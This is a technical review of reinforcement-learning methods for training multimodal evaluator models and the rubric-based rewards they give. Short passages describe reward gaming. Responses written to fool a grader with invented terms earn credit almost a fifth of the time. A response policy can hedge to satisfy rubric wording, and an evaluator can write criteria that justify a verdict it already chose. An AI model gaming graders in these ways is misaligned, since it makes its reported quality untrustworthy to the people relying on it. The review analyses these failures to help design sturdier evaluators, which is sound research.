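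The reward has three parts: up to 0.2 for following the format, 1 for preferring the labeled response, and 1 for consistency when the order of the responses changes. To measure consistency, the program swaps the two responses in the input, swaps the labels A and B in the first three stages of the evaluator's own output, and deletes the last two stages. The evaluator then writes those two stages again and should now prefer the other letter. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the evaluator chose A about twice as often as B, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards the split was nearly even.

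MJ1 adapts the idea from *J1* (2025), a text-only evaluator that, according to MJ1, gives the consistency reward only if the verdict is correct in both orders. MJ1's rule seems looser because, as described, a wrong verdict that switches letters when the responses are swapped also earns the reward, for a total of 1.2, the same as a right verdict that doesn't switch. The consistency test reuses the original observations and checks, so it can reveal a preference for the first position but not a misread image.

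Each group has 32 judgments and their 32 swapped copies. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average reward, not divided by the standard deviation. Kumar and colleagues skip any pair for which all 32 original verdicts are wrong, because the evaluator could learn only better formatting from it.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Training it first on example reasoning and then with GRPO raised its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 response pairs, from 58.5% to 77.0%.

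| Type of response pair | Before | MJ1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated from text | 60.0% | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Edited images | 59.5% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Mixed text and images | 57.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Visual reasoning | 57.3% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| **Average** | **58.5%** | **77.0%** | **76.3%** |

Kumar and colleagues say MJ1 surpasses Gemini 3 Pro, but the 0.7-point lead is about the size of the sampling error on 4,000 pairs. Matching Gemini with a model this small is still impressive. MJ1 is ahead on generated and edited images and behind on visual reasoning, the category closest to grading written answers about a picture. The 16-point gain on mixed text and images is also encouraging, because none of the 70,000 training examples came from that category.

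It's hard to tell which parts of the design produced the gains, because both ablations used the untrained model. In the first, replacing ordinary reasoning with the five-stage prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the smaller gain could easily be chance, and even the larger one isn't conclusive.

The second ablation replaced the images. Consistency was highest with the real images, lower with a blank gray square, and lowest with images from other questions. Kumar and colleagues argue that the model described the wrong pictures accurately, so its descriptions conflicted with the responses' claims. That suggests consistency depends on the image to some extent. But they didn't train a version without the five stages or without the consistency reward, and they didn't report the model's accuracy after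 the supervised stage alone, so the 18.5-point gain could come mostly from ordinary training on 70,000 labeled pairs.

### Ranking by the amount of damage

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper at ICML 2026, also aims to stop evaluators from rewarding fluent answers that are wrong about the image. It does this by building such errors into the training data. Its evaluator, Perception-Judge, learns from about 3,000 sets of three responses, each made up of one response and two deliberately altered versions of it.

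For example, the question might be how many people can ride the miniature train in the photograph if each car seats two. In the original response, the train has four cars and the answer is eight. The first perturbation changes only what the response says about the image, from four cars to six, so the answer becomes twelve. The second keeps the six cars but adds a reasoning error, so the answer becomes ten. After a separate prompt checks that the original response matches the known answer, a strong VLM such as GPT-5 writes both perturbations. A filter then removes any perturbation that still reaches the right answer.

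The evaluator scores all three responses, and the reward depends on how the scores rank them. The correct ranking puts the original response first, the one with a visual error second, and the one with both errors last.

| Order given by the evaluator | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original, visual error, both errors | 1 |
| Original, both errors, visual error | 2/3 |
| Visual error, original, both errors | 2/3 |
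| Visual error, both errors, original | 1/3 |
| Both errors, original, visual error | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, original | 0 |

The paper derives these values from an edit distance, but they equal the share of the three pairs that the evaluator put in the right order. An output in the wrong format receives a reward of 0. Partial credit helps GRPO because a group with no perfect ranking can still contain better and worse ones. A drawback is that the second and third rows both receive 2/3. Confusing the two flawed responses does little harm, but preferring the visual error to the original is the mistake that Perception-Judge is meant to avoid.

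The developers trained two versions with five samples per group. One started from FLEX-Judge's image evaluator and the other from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open VLM that reasons before it answers. They tested both on Chen and colleagues' benchmark.

| Measure | Flex-Judge-7B | After training | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores, as reported | 0.404 | 0.466 | 0.419 | 0.457 |
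| Correlation, plain average of the 14 datasets | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.381 |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties included | 51.4% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Pairwise accuracy, without ties | 62.3% | 64.5% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Distance from the human ranking (lower is better) | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.498 | 0.444 |

All the measures improved, mostly by a little. However, Perception-Judge scores responses less well than GPT-4o, despite the claim that the two are about equal. GPT-4o's listed correlation of 0.439 is the plain average of its results on the 14 datasets, while Perception-Judge's reported figures were calculated differently, possibly by pooling all the responses. On the plain average, both versions of Perception-Judge are well below GPT-4o, though above LLaVA-Critic-7B at 0.314.

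The improvement on the targeted mistake is larger. When the developers paired correct responses with versions containing only a visual error, Flex-Judge-7B failed to prefer the correct one in 23.5% of cases and Perception-Judge in 14.3%. This test favors Perception-Judge because it was trained on the same kind of error.

An ablation on the Flex-Judge version suggests that the perturbations matter less than the paper's argument implies. GRPO on ordinary preference pairs, with a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response higher, raised the reported correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Switching to pairs made from the perturbed responses raised it to 0.458, and the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. About 70% of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on existing data.

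### Training on several tasks at once

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) asked whether one evaluator can learn several kinds of judging together. They trained MT-RL-Judge, which started from the same 30-billion-parameter model family as MJ1, on six yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an image is safe or matches its caption. Each judgment earns 1 point for the right answer and 1 for the right format, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. GRPO samples 20 judgments per example.

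The table compares it with supervised fine-tuning on the same six tasks. The measure is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight.

| Task | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image look natural? | 68.0 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Is its technical quality good? | 63.2 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Is the scene logically plausible? | 64.8 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
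| Does the text match the image? (SeeTRUE) | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Does the text match the image? (ImageReward) | 55.1 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| Is the image safe? | 72.8 | 89.5 | 85.2 |
| **Average of the six** | **67.3** | **79.9** | **79.7** |
| New format: which image matches the text? | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
| New format: which image is safer? | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |

Reinforcement learning did no better on average than supervised fine-tuning on the tasks used in training. MT-RL-Judge was the best of the five versions tested, which included some trained on a single task, on only two of the six tasks, although Wu and colleagues describe it as consistently outperforming strong baselines.

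When the task changed from judging one image to choosing between two, the supervised model did worse than it had before training. Prometheus-Vision similarly could not follow prompts that asked for a comparison. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept its ability to compare images and improved by nine points on safety.

This result may have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. The supervised prompts asked for a single word with no explanation, while the reinforcement learning prompts asked for reasoning first. A model trained only to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe" could easily struggle with a different question. To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning, Wu and colleagues would have needed to train a supervised model to reason before answering too.

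### Which evaluators take a user's rubric

None of these five evaluators trains on rubrics that users wrote.

| Evaluator | Output | Criteria in its prompt | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | The better response, or a tie | None | Overall preference |
| R1-Reward | The better response | None | Overall preference |
| MJ1 | Two scores from 1 to 10 | A fixed list for each of four task types | Overall preference |
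| Perception-Judge | A score for each response | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail | Amount of deliberate damage |
| MT-RL-Judge | Yes or no | One fixed definition per task | That task's criterion |

MJ1 looks closest to accepting a rubric, because its prompt has a slot for criteria that a user could fill with anything. But each training pair has one preference label, whatever the criteria. The training would therefore not have taught MJ1 to choose a clearer but less accurate response when a user asked only about clarity. The first four evaluators learn one general idea of a better response, and the developers of the first two deliberately left criteria out.

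MT-RL-Judge almost certainly uses the same images with three sets of labels for its tasks on naturalness, technical quality and plausibility, since each task has exactly 6,049 images from the same benchmark. The evaluator therefore has to answer "yes" under one criterion and "no" under another for the same picture, which the Perception Collection never requires for a response. MT-RL-Judge's developers don't emphasize this difference. Six fixed tasks are far too few to teach the evaluator to follow any criterion a user might write, but labeling the same images under thousands of criteria might. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is closer to that aim, since its prompt makes the supplied checklist the only standard.

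### From pairs to scores

A reward of 1 or 0 suits pairs because a choice between two responses has no near misses. A score from 1 to 5 does, and a reward for exact matches ignores them, as the usual supervised loss does. A distance-based reward gives credit for being close. One version, for a score s and a label y, is

r = 1 − |s − y| / 4

Suppose the label is 4 and the evaluator samples the scores 4, 3, 5 and 1.

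| Sampled score | Exact-match reward | Advantage | Distance-based reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −1.61 |

Training with exact matching discourages the 3 as much as the 1, whereas the distance-based reward slightly encourages the near misses and strongly discourages the 1. If no sample were exactly right, with scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1, every exact-match reward would be zero and the group would provide no training signal, but the distance-based reward would still favor the 3s. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), which applies GRPO to medical answers, gives the same reason for preserving partial credit.

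A distance-based reward also makes sense because score labels are less certain than most preferences. In the prompt from *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a 3 requires "a fair level" of relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness, and a 4 requires "a high degree". Two careful people could easily disagree by a point, and the requested scores in the Perception Collection may be off by as much. When a label is off by one, exact matching gives nothing to an evaluator that scores the response correctly, while a distance-based reward deducts only a quarter of a point.

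The distance measure affects how the evaluator scores a response when it is uncertain. Suppose it can't identify the telephone, and the right score is equally likely to be 1 or 5. With exact matching, its best choice is 1 or 5. With the formula above, every score from 1 to 5 has the same expected reward of 0.5. If the penalty is the squared distance, r = 1 − (s − y)² / 16, then a 3 earns 0.75 on average and a 1 or a 5 earns 0.5. A squared penalty could therefore push scores toward the middle of the scale. An exact-match or absolute-distance reward would be safer for users who want to filter out bad responses.

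Some text evaluators are already trained with rewards that depend on how far their scores are from human scores. JudgeLRM's reward includes this difference, according to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. None of the five image evaluators uses such a reward.

Developers could also train on rankings under a rubric to avoid relying on exact scores. The Perception Collection has five responses to each instruction, which make ten pairs, and the reward could be the share of those pairs that the evaluator orders correctly. But a ranking reward can't teach the evaluator what a particular score means. Scoring three responses 5, 4 and 3 earns the same reward as scoring them 3, 2 and 1, even if the user's rubric allows a 5 only for responses that identify every object. To learn what each score means, the evaluator needs at least part of its reward to depend on the score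 itself.

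## Checking a list of criteria one by one

An evaluator scoring from 1 to 5 has to distinguish adjacent levels, such as "some" objects from "most" in the rubric for the telephone photograph. With a list of criteria, it instead makes several smaller decisions, marking each criterion met or unmet. Here is an invented list for the same photograph, applied to a response that names the telephone and the papers but says the adapter connects to the phone line.

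| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the telephone | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains that the adapter supplies power | 2 | No | 0 |
| Mentions the printed papers | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score is

S = G × Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

G is 1 if the response meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. With no mandatory criteria, this response scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the criterion about the adapter is mandatory, the response scores 0.

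With weights alone, a response can make up for a serious failure by succeeding elsewhere. That is fine for a photograph of a desk, but someone grading descriptions of medicine labels wouldn't want to give 0.67 to a response with the right drug and the wrong dose. Mandatory criteria prevent this by giving a zero to any response that fails one, but they also magnify the evaluator's mistakes. If it judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and four are mandatory, a response that meets all four still has about a 19% chance of getting a zero (1 − 0.95⁴).

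A list also covers only what its writer thought of. A response that meets all three criteria above and then describes a stapler that isn't in the photograph still gets full marks, whereas a grader using the 1-to-5 rubric could at least deduct for inaccuracy. A list this specific works for only one image, so most systems have a model write the lists.

### Mandatory facts in PerceptionRubrics

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory criteria to grade how well VLMs describe dense images such as documents, charts and app screens. The benchmark has 1,038 images and 10,718 criteria. Each image has about four "Must-Right" criteria for essential facts and about six "Easy-Wrong" criteria for details that models tend to get wrong. A response that misses any Must-Right fact scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of Easy-Wrong criteria it meets.

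For a phone's settings page, the Must-Right facts might be the title "Settings", the Airplane Mode option, the selected "General" tab and the navigation bar at the bottom. A response that described everything else on the screen but didn't say which tab was selected would score zero. To keep the scoring from being too harsh, the prompt for everyday scenes specifies general facts, such as "a dog" instead of "a Golden Retriever", and excludes most colors and materials.

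To make the criteria, Wei and colleagues first have three proprietary models describe each image, then rank and rewrite the descriptions for up to two rounds. They discard images on which the models can't agree on the best description, and people check the rest. Gemini-3-Pro then writes the Must-Right criteria from the image and the agreed description. For the Easy-Wrong criteria, it looks for common mistakes by comparing other VLMs' responses with that description. These criteria target errors that models actually make, unlike the staged flaws in the Perception Collection. However, all three models could agree on a wrong description, and only the human check protects against that.

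The table shows how much difference the mandatory facts make. The fourth column is calculated from the second and gives the share of images that would pass if a model's misses were independent and each image had 3.9 criteria, the benchmark's average.

| Model | Must-Right criteria met | Images with all of them met | Expected if misses were independent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% | 26.2% | 19% | 8.4 |
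| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.3% | 25% | 12.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.5% | 72.2% | 71% | 51.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 95.7% | 84.5% | 84% | 69.0 |

Wei and colleagues call the difference between the second and third columns a "Reliability Gap" and interpret it as a systematic failure to get all the facts right together. The fourth column suggests the simpler explanation that a model that misses 8.5% of facts will fairly often miss at least one fact in a set of four. The models do slightly better than they would if their misses were independent. The gap matters to a user who needs every fact, but it isn't evidence of a separate weakness.

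The evidence that these scores match human preferences is also thin. Wei and colleagues ranked five models by score and got the same order as the ratings on Vision Arena, where people vote between responses. However, the plain share of Easy-Wrong criteria met also gives this order, so the ranking would have matched without any mandatory facts. The models also range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which makes them fairly easy to rank.

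The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is given the response and the criteria but not the image, so it can't detect a false statement unless some criterion mentions it. The results seem fairly stable across graders. When Wei and colleagues used GPT-5.5 instead, the scores of three models rose by about 6% but their order stayed the same.

### How RLR3 checks each criterion

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes RLR3, a system from Huawei that uses lists of criteria to train a VLM. Grading errors do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because if the evaluator consistently gives credit for a certain kind of bad response, the VLM will learn to produce more responses of that kind. RLR3 therefore checks criteria with a fixed program wherever it can and leaves the rest to a model's judgment. The process has five steps.

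1. Several frontier models each propose a list for the question and image. Another prompt merges the lists and keeps the criteria that most of them included. Each criterion is essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3.
2. A criterion that asks for a specific value, such as a label, a number, a time or the position of an object, gets a fixed check. Any other criterion gets a written reference.
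3. For a fixed check, the evaluator copies the relevant value out of the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The program accepts equivalent forms, so "2/3" matches 4/6.
4. For the other criteria, the evaluator compares the response with the written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The program adds up the weighted scores. The total becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if the response only partly meets two or more of them.

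In one example, the question is which component in a power plant diagram uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer is "Boiler". The response discussed combustion at length, referred to "the main heat exchange vessel", and said that the exact label depended on the terminology. When the evaluator had to copy out the component's name, it found none, and the program gave the response 0. The evaluator gave the same response full credit when judging it directly, because the description matched what a boiler does.

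The evaluator is a text-only language model, so it has no access to the image, and during step 3 it doesn't get the correct value either. Both restrictions exist because an evaluator that has the answer may credit the response with it even if the response never gave it.

Before adding up the scores, RLR3 stretches them within each group of responses to the same question. If three responses transcribe a line of text with similarity scores of 0.92, 0.96 and 1, all above the passing threshold, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This helps GRPO, which learns from differences within a group. But the rule for essential criteria uses the stretched scores, so a response's reward depends on the others in its group. A response that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria gets zero if another response is perfect on both, but full credit on both if every response scores 0.92. That may be acceptable in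 training, but it makes the score unsuitable to report to a user as a grade.

### What the 95.0% measures

The developers collected responses to 18,251 questions and had several frontier models grade each response against its list of criteria. They used the median credit for each criterion as the label. They then trained the evaluator with reinforcement learning, giving one reward for output in the right format and another for the share of criteria on which its extracted value or credit matched the label. They did not reward or penalize its written reasoning.

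They tested it on another 1,000 responses with 3,148 criteria, about 61% of which had fixed checks.

| Training | Criteria graded correctly | Responses with every criterion correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.3% | 85.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 87.3% |

The test labels also come from frontier models, so the 95.0% measures agreement with those models, not with people. If the models share a mistake, an evaluator that repeats it is marked correct. Even against these labels, the evaluator gets at least one criterion wrong in about one in eight responses, and a single error on an essential criterion can reduce the whole reward to zero.

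Supervised fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that reinforcement learning taught the evaluator to reason about the rubric instead of imitating its teachers, but its advantage was about 22 criteria out of 3,148, which could be chance. Part of the untrained model's problem was that it used the right kind of check only 82.0% of the time.

A second test is more informative about training. The developers made 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often the evaluator gave them undeserved credit. They also removed the safeguards to see what each contributed.

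| | RLR3 | Evaluator sees the image | Nothing hidden | No fixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved credit: no final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Undeserved credit: off-topic | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Undeserved credit: wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Undeserved credit: written to fool the evaluator | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary responses | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

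Each safeguard helps a little, but responses written to fool the evaluator still succeed almost a fifth of the time. Some of these hide a missing answer behind invented technical terms or needless mathematics. The bottom row, the most useful for choosing an evaluator, shows that accuracy on ordinary responses is nearly the same in all four versions and slightly higher without the fixed checks. A standard accuracy test therefore wouldn't have shown that the checks were worth having.

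### When the evaluator writes the list

Many users supply no criteria, so some evaluators write their own list before they compare two responses. Training that rewards only the verdict does little to improve these lists. An evaluator can pick a winner first and then write criteria to justify the choice.

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, address this with Proxy-GRM, which tests each rubric on a second evaluator. The main evaluator sees the image, the question and both responses, then writes a rubric, an assessment and a verdict. The second evaluator, called the proxy, receives the same image, question and responses along with the rubric, and reaches its own verdict. The reward is

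r = r_verdict + r_proxy + 0.5 × r_format

The first two terms are +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and the last is 1 or 0. If its output is in the correct format, the main evaluator earns 2.5 when both verdicts are right, 0.5 when only one is, and −1.5 when both are wrong. A rubric that misleads the proxy therefore lowers the reward by two points, even when the main evaluator chose correctly.

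Both evaluators started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding the proxy's reward raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.17% to 75.22%, or about 38 more correct judgments across the 1,247 pairs. Accuracy rose by only 0.34 points on Multimodal RewardBench and did not improve on the MM-RLHF benchmark.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the finished rubrics to other evaluators to see whether the criteria helped a model that hadn't written them. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

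| Evaluator using the rubric | Its own rubrics | Rubrics from training on verdicts alone | Rubrics from training with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.9% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.3% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 63.6% | 67.8% | 69.9% |

The rubrics transfer to other evaluators, but most of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. Adding the proxy to the training improves results by a further 0.4 to 2.0 points. The large benefit without the proxy would be surprising if rubrics trained only on the verdict were mere justifications.

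One possible explanation is that the rubric conveys which response its writer preferred. The evaluator writes the rubric after seeing both responses, so if it prefers the shorter one, it can list "concise" as a criterion and give it a high weight. Another evaluator that follows this rubric will tend to choose the same response, whether or not conciseness matters for the question. The proxy's reward encourages this as much as it encourages sound criteria. The evaluator couldn't do this if it wrote the rubric before seeing the responses.

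Results also depended on how the proxy was trained. Using a proxy trained only by supervised fine-tuning gave better results than using one with further reinforcement learning (75.22% compared with 73.38%). Qiu and colleagues think that rewarding only the verdict made the second proxy's assessments less consistent. That proxy may also have learned to pick the better response from its other inputs, without using the rubric, and a proxy that ignores the rubric can't distinguish a good rubric from a bad one.

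*DeltaRubric* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one VLM in two roles to compare a pair of responses. As planner, the VLM writes a list of neutral checks for that image and pair, focusing on the points where the responses differ. As verifier, it carries out the checks against the image and question, then chooses the better response. Both roles are trained together with reinforcement learning.

Suppose one response calls the object in a photograph a telephone and the other calls it a television remote. The criterion "identifies the telephone" assumes an answer that could be wrong. A neutral question, such as "Is the object beside the papers a telephone or a remote?", doesn't supply the answer, so the verifier has to look at the image. This is meant to prevent what Liu and colleagues call "lazy judging", in which an evaluator relies on what sounds plausible instead.

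On VL-RewardBench, DeltaRubric improved on the untrained Qwen3-VL models by 22.6 points at 4 billion parameters and 18.8 points at 8 billion. These large gains combine the effects of the checklist and reinforcement learning. LLaVA-Critic-R1 gained 10.8 points on the same benchmark from reinforcement learning without any criteria, though it started from a different model. Liu and colleagues report that DeltaRubric also did much better than baselines without rubrics, which is stronger evidence for the checklist.

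Checking only the differences between two responses works for pairwise comparison but not for scoring. If both responses mistake the telephone for a remote, the error goes unchecked because they agree on it, and the better of the two wrong answers wins.

### A list that predicts the label or one the user wants

The results for both systems measure how often the evaluator picks the response labeled as preferred. An evaluator can do this well using a list that leaves out most of what a user cares about.

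For the question about the height of the woman between Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal, an evaluator could write a list with the single criterion "gives a believable height for an adult". That criterion is enough to prefer the answer of around 5 feet to the answer of 3 feet. Any proxy using the list would probably make the same choice, so the list would receive full reward in Proxy-GRM. But the list includes none of the benchmark's three criteria, and an answer that scored 0.2 under the weights used earlier would get full marks on it.

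Better training on these labels also can't teach the evaluator to infer preferences that its input doesn't reveal. Suppose one user wants a short description of a photograph and another wants every detail, but both type "Describe this image". The evaluator receives the same input from each, so it can't tell that they need different lists of criteria. At best, it can learn what the people who made the labels usually preferred.

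A direct test would have users write their criteria before seeing the evaluator's. Researchers could then measure how many of each user's criteria appear in the evaluator's list, how many extra criteria the evaluator adds, and how often the two lists lead to different grades for the same response. Preference accuracy can't replace any of these measurements. Comparing the grades matters because two lists with little in common may still lead to the same grade for most responses.

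Self-written criteria don't always help predict the label either. In Qiu and colleagues' results, UnifiedReward-SFT scored 66.1% on VL-RewardBench without a generated rubric and 63.6% with its own. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a larger drop for text, from an average of 87.0 on three benchmarks for the plain baseline to 78.5 with self-written rubrics. The paper attributes this to the new criteria overriding the model's general sense of quality without replacing it with anything sharper. Users with particular preferences can most safely use a generated list as a draft to edit.

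### Criterion grades as a training reward

Developers can also use criterion grades to train the model that writes the responses. The usual reward for a question about an image depends only on the final answer, so a response that reads a chart correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake gets the same reward as one that misreads everything. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for the intermediate steps.

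The dataset has 50,248 questions and 352,938 criteria, or about seven per question. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the criteria from the image, the question and a reference answer. About 59% of the criteria concern what the image shows, 29% the reasoning and 12% the instructions. Positive criteria have weights from 1 to 5. Other criteria, called pitfalls, describe likely mistakes the response should avoid.

Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B grades each criterion as met or unmet from the text alone. If R_ans is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_rub is the weighted share of positive criteria met, the reward is

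R = 0.5 × R_ans + 0.5 × R_rub

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a response meets all but the second, R_rub is 4/6. The response earns 0.83 if its final answer is right and 0.33 if it's wrong. If it falls into a listed pitfall, it earns nothing from either part.

In the main version, GRPO compares 12 responses on each criterion separately instead of comparing only their total rewards. The grader quotes the sentence that decided its verdict, and the credit or blame applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. If a response reads a chart correctly in its second sentence and makes an error in its fifth, the credit for reading the chart doesn't reinforce the error. The method is approximate because everything before the quoted sentence shares the credit, whether or not it contributed.

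Tian and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on 874,000 examples, and then compared rewards with and without criteria.

| Model | General and academic questions | Visual math, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 67.63 | 58.56 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 64.93 | 58.45 |
| Then GRPO on the final answer | 66.25 | 61.94 |
| Then GRPO with criteria | 68.04 | 62.45 |

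The criteria added 1.79 points in the first group and 0.51 in the second. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. Compared with answer-only training, the score on the standard version of MMMU-Pro rose from 55.72 to 58.15, while the MathVerse score fell from 52.16 to 49.37. In the first group, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the average by 2.7 points, so the finished model is only 0.41 points better than the model Tian and colleagues started with.

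The two GRPO runs also used different batch sizes, which could explain some of the difference in their results. The answer-only run collected responses to 480 questions at a time and updated the model after every 96, while the run with criteria collected responses to 192 and updated once. Limiting credit to part of the response seems to matter little, since a simpler version that combined all the criteria into one reward averaged 67.74 on the first group, 0.30 lower.

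RLR3 produced gains of a similar size. It raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training on answers alone with the same data raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. In both projects, much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from rewarding correct answers, and the criteria added a point or two at most.

Any reward based on criteria can encourage responses that satisfy the wording without being good. A VLM might learn to make many claims about an image so that some match the list. If it can't tell whether an object is a telephone or a remote, it could mention both, and a text-only grader might count "identifies the telephone" as met. The pitfalls in V-Rubrics are meant to prevent this, but they work only for mistakes that Gemini-3-Pro predicted. RLR3 doesn't list pitfalls, but it gives zero to responses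 that are too long, repeat themselves or mix languages. Its essential criteria also prevent a response from earning credit for minor points while missing the main one.

V-Rubrics states the correct facts in its criteria, as in "States the answer is 42", so the grader always sees them when it judges a response. RLR3's test of bad responses suggests this is risky, because its evaluator gave more undeserved credit when nothing was hidden. RLR3 keeps correct values out of its criteria for this reason. Tian and colleagues protect against undeserved credit mainly by basing half of the reward on the final answer. A response with a wrong answer can therefore get at most 0.5, but it can still get the full 0.5 if the grader judges every criterion met and the response avoids the listed pitfalls.

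## How closely trained evaluators agree with people

An evaluator can agree closely with its teacher and much less closely with people. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the teacher's, and the teacher's have a correlation of 0.8 with people's on the same responses. The evaluator's correlation with people could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If E is the evaluator, T the teacher and P the people, r_EP must lie between the two values of

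r_ET · r_TP ± √[(1 − r_ET²)(1 − r_TP²)]

The evaluator's agreement with people is near the bottom of the range if it mostly learned the teacher's mistakes, and near the top if it learned the teacher's sound judgments without the mistakes. The only way to tell which happened is to compare the evaluator's grades with people's.

Prometheus-Vision clearly learned to imitate GPT-4V on some tasks. On LLaVA-Bench, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.786 between the 13-billion-parameter evaluator's scores and GPT-4V's, and 0.769 between two sets of GPT-4V's own scores. The evaluator couldn't realistically do better, since GPT-4V's own scores are no more consistent than that. It matched GPT-4V much less closely on short answers, with correlations of 0.393 on VQAv2 and 0.512 on TextVQA, compared with 0.681 and 0.791 between GPT-4V's own sets of scores. GPT-4, which had only a caption of each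 image, was closer to GPT-4V on both benchmarks.

### The 45-item study

Lee and colleagues compared the evaluator with people on 45 items, 15 each from LLaVA-Bench, VisIT-Bench and Perception-Bench, and wrote a rubric for each item by hand. The handwritten rubrics make this study more relevant to real users than the larger comparison with GPT-4V, where GPT-4V wrote the rubrics. Nine undergraduates scored the responses, which came from GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5-13B and the small open VLM Fuyu-8B.

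The table gives the correlation between each grader's scores and the students' scores. The intervals use Fisher's method, which converts r to z = artanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. Each of the 45 items counts once, so n = 45.

| Grader | What it has besides the text | Correlation with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Image | 0.771 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | Caption | 0.734 | 0.56 to 0.85 |
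| Prometheus-Vision 13B | Image | 0.674 | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | Caption | 0.493 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| METEOR | Nothing | 0.489 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
| Prometheus 13B | Caption | 0.450 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| ROUGE-1 | Nothing | 0.314 | 0.02 to 0.56 |

Prometheus-Vision probably agrees with people more closely than METEOR, a word-overlap metric. All the graders scored the same items, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Still, if the scores of Prometheus-Vision and METEOR have a correlation of about 0.5, a standard test gives a p-value of roughly 0.11 for the difference in their agreement with people. The study can't rank Prometheus-Vision against GPT-4 or GPT-4V. About 120 items would have narrowed Prometheus-Vision's interval to 0.1 on either side.

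The results for single benchmarks are even less certain, and the preprint reports one of them inconsistently. For LLaVA-Bench, the introduction gives a correlation of 0.786 with people and 0.639 with GPT-4V, but the results section gives 0.639 for people, and the table of correlations with GPT-4V lists 0.786. The introduction almost certainly swaps the two figures, which would mean that Prometheus-Vision agrees with its teacher, GPT-4V, more than with people on this benchmark.

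The correlation of 0.639 is based on only 15 items, and its confidence interval is about 0.19 to 0.87. On Perception-Bench, the evaluator's correlation with people was 0.870, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.96. These intervals are too wide to show that the evaluator is better on one benchmark than the other, or that it agrees with GPT-4V more than with people.

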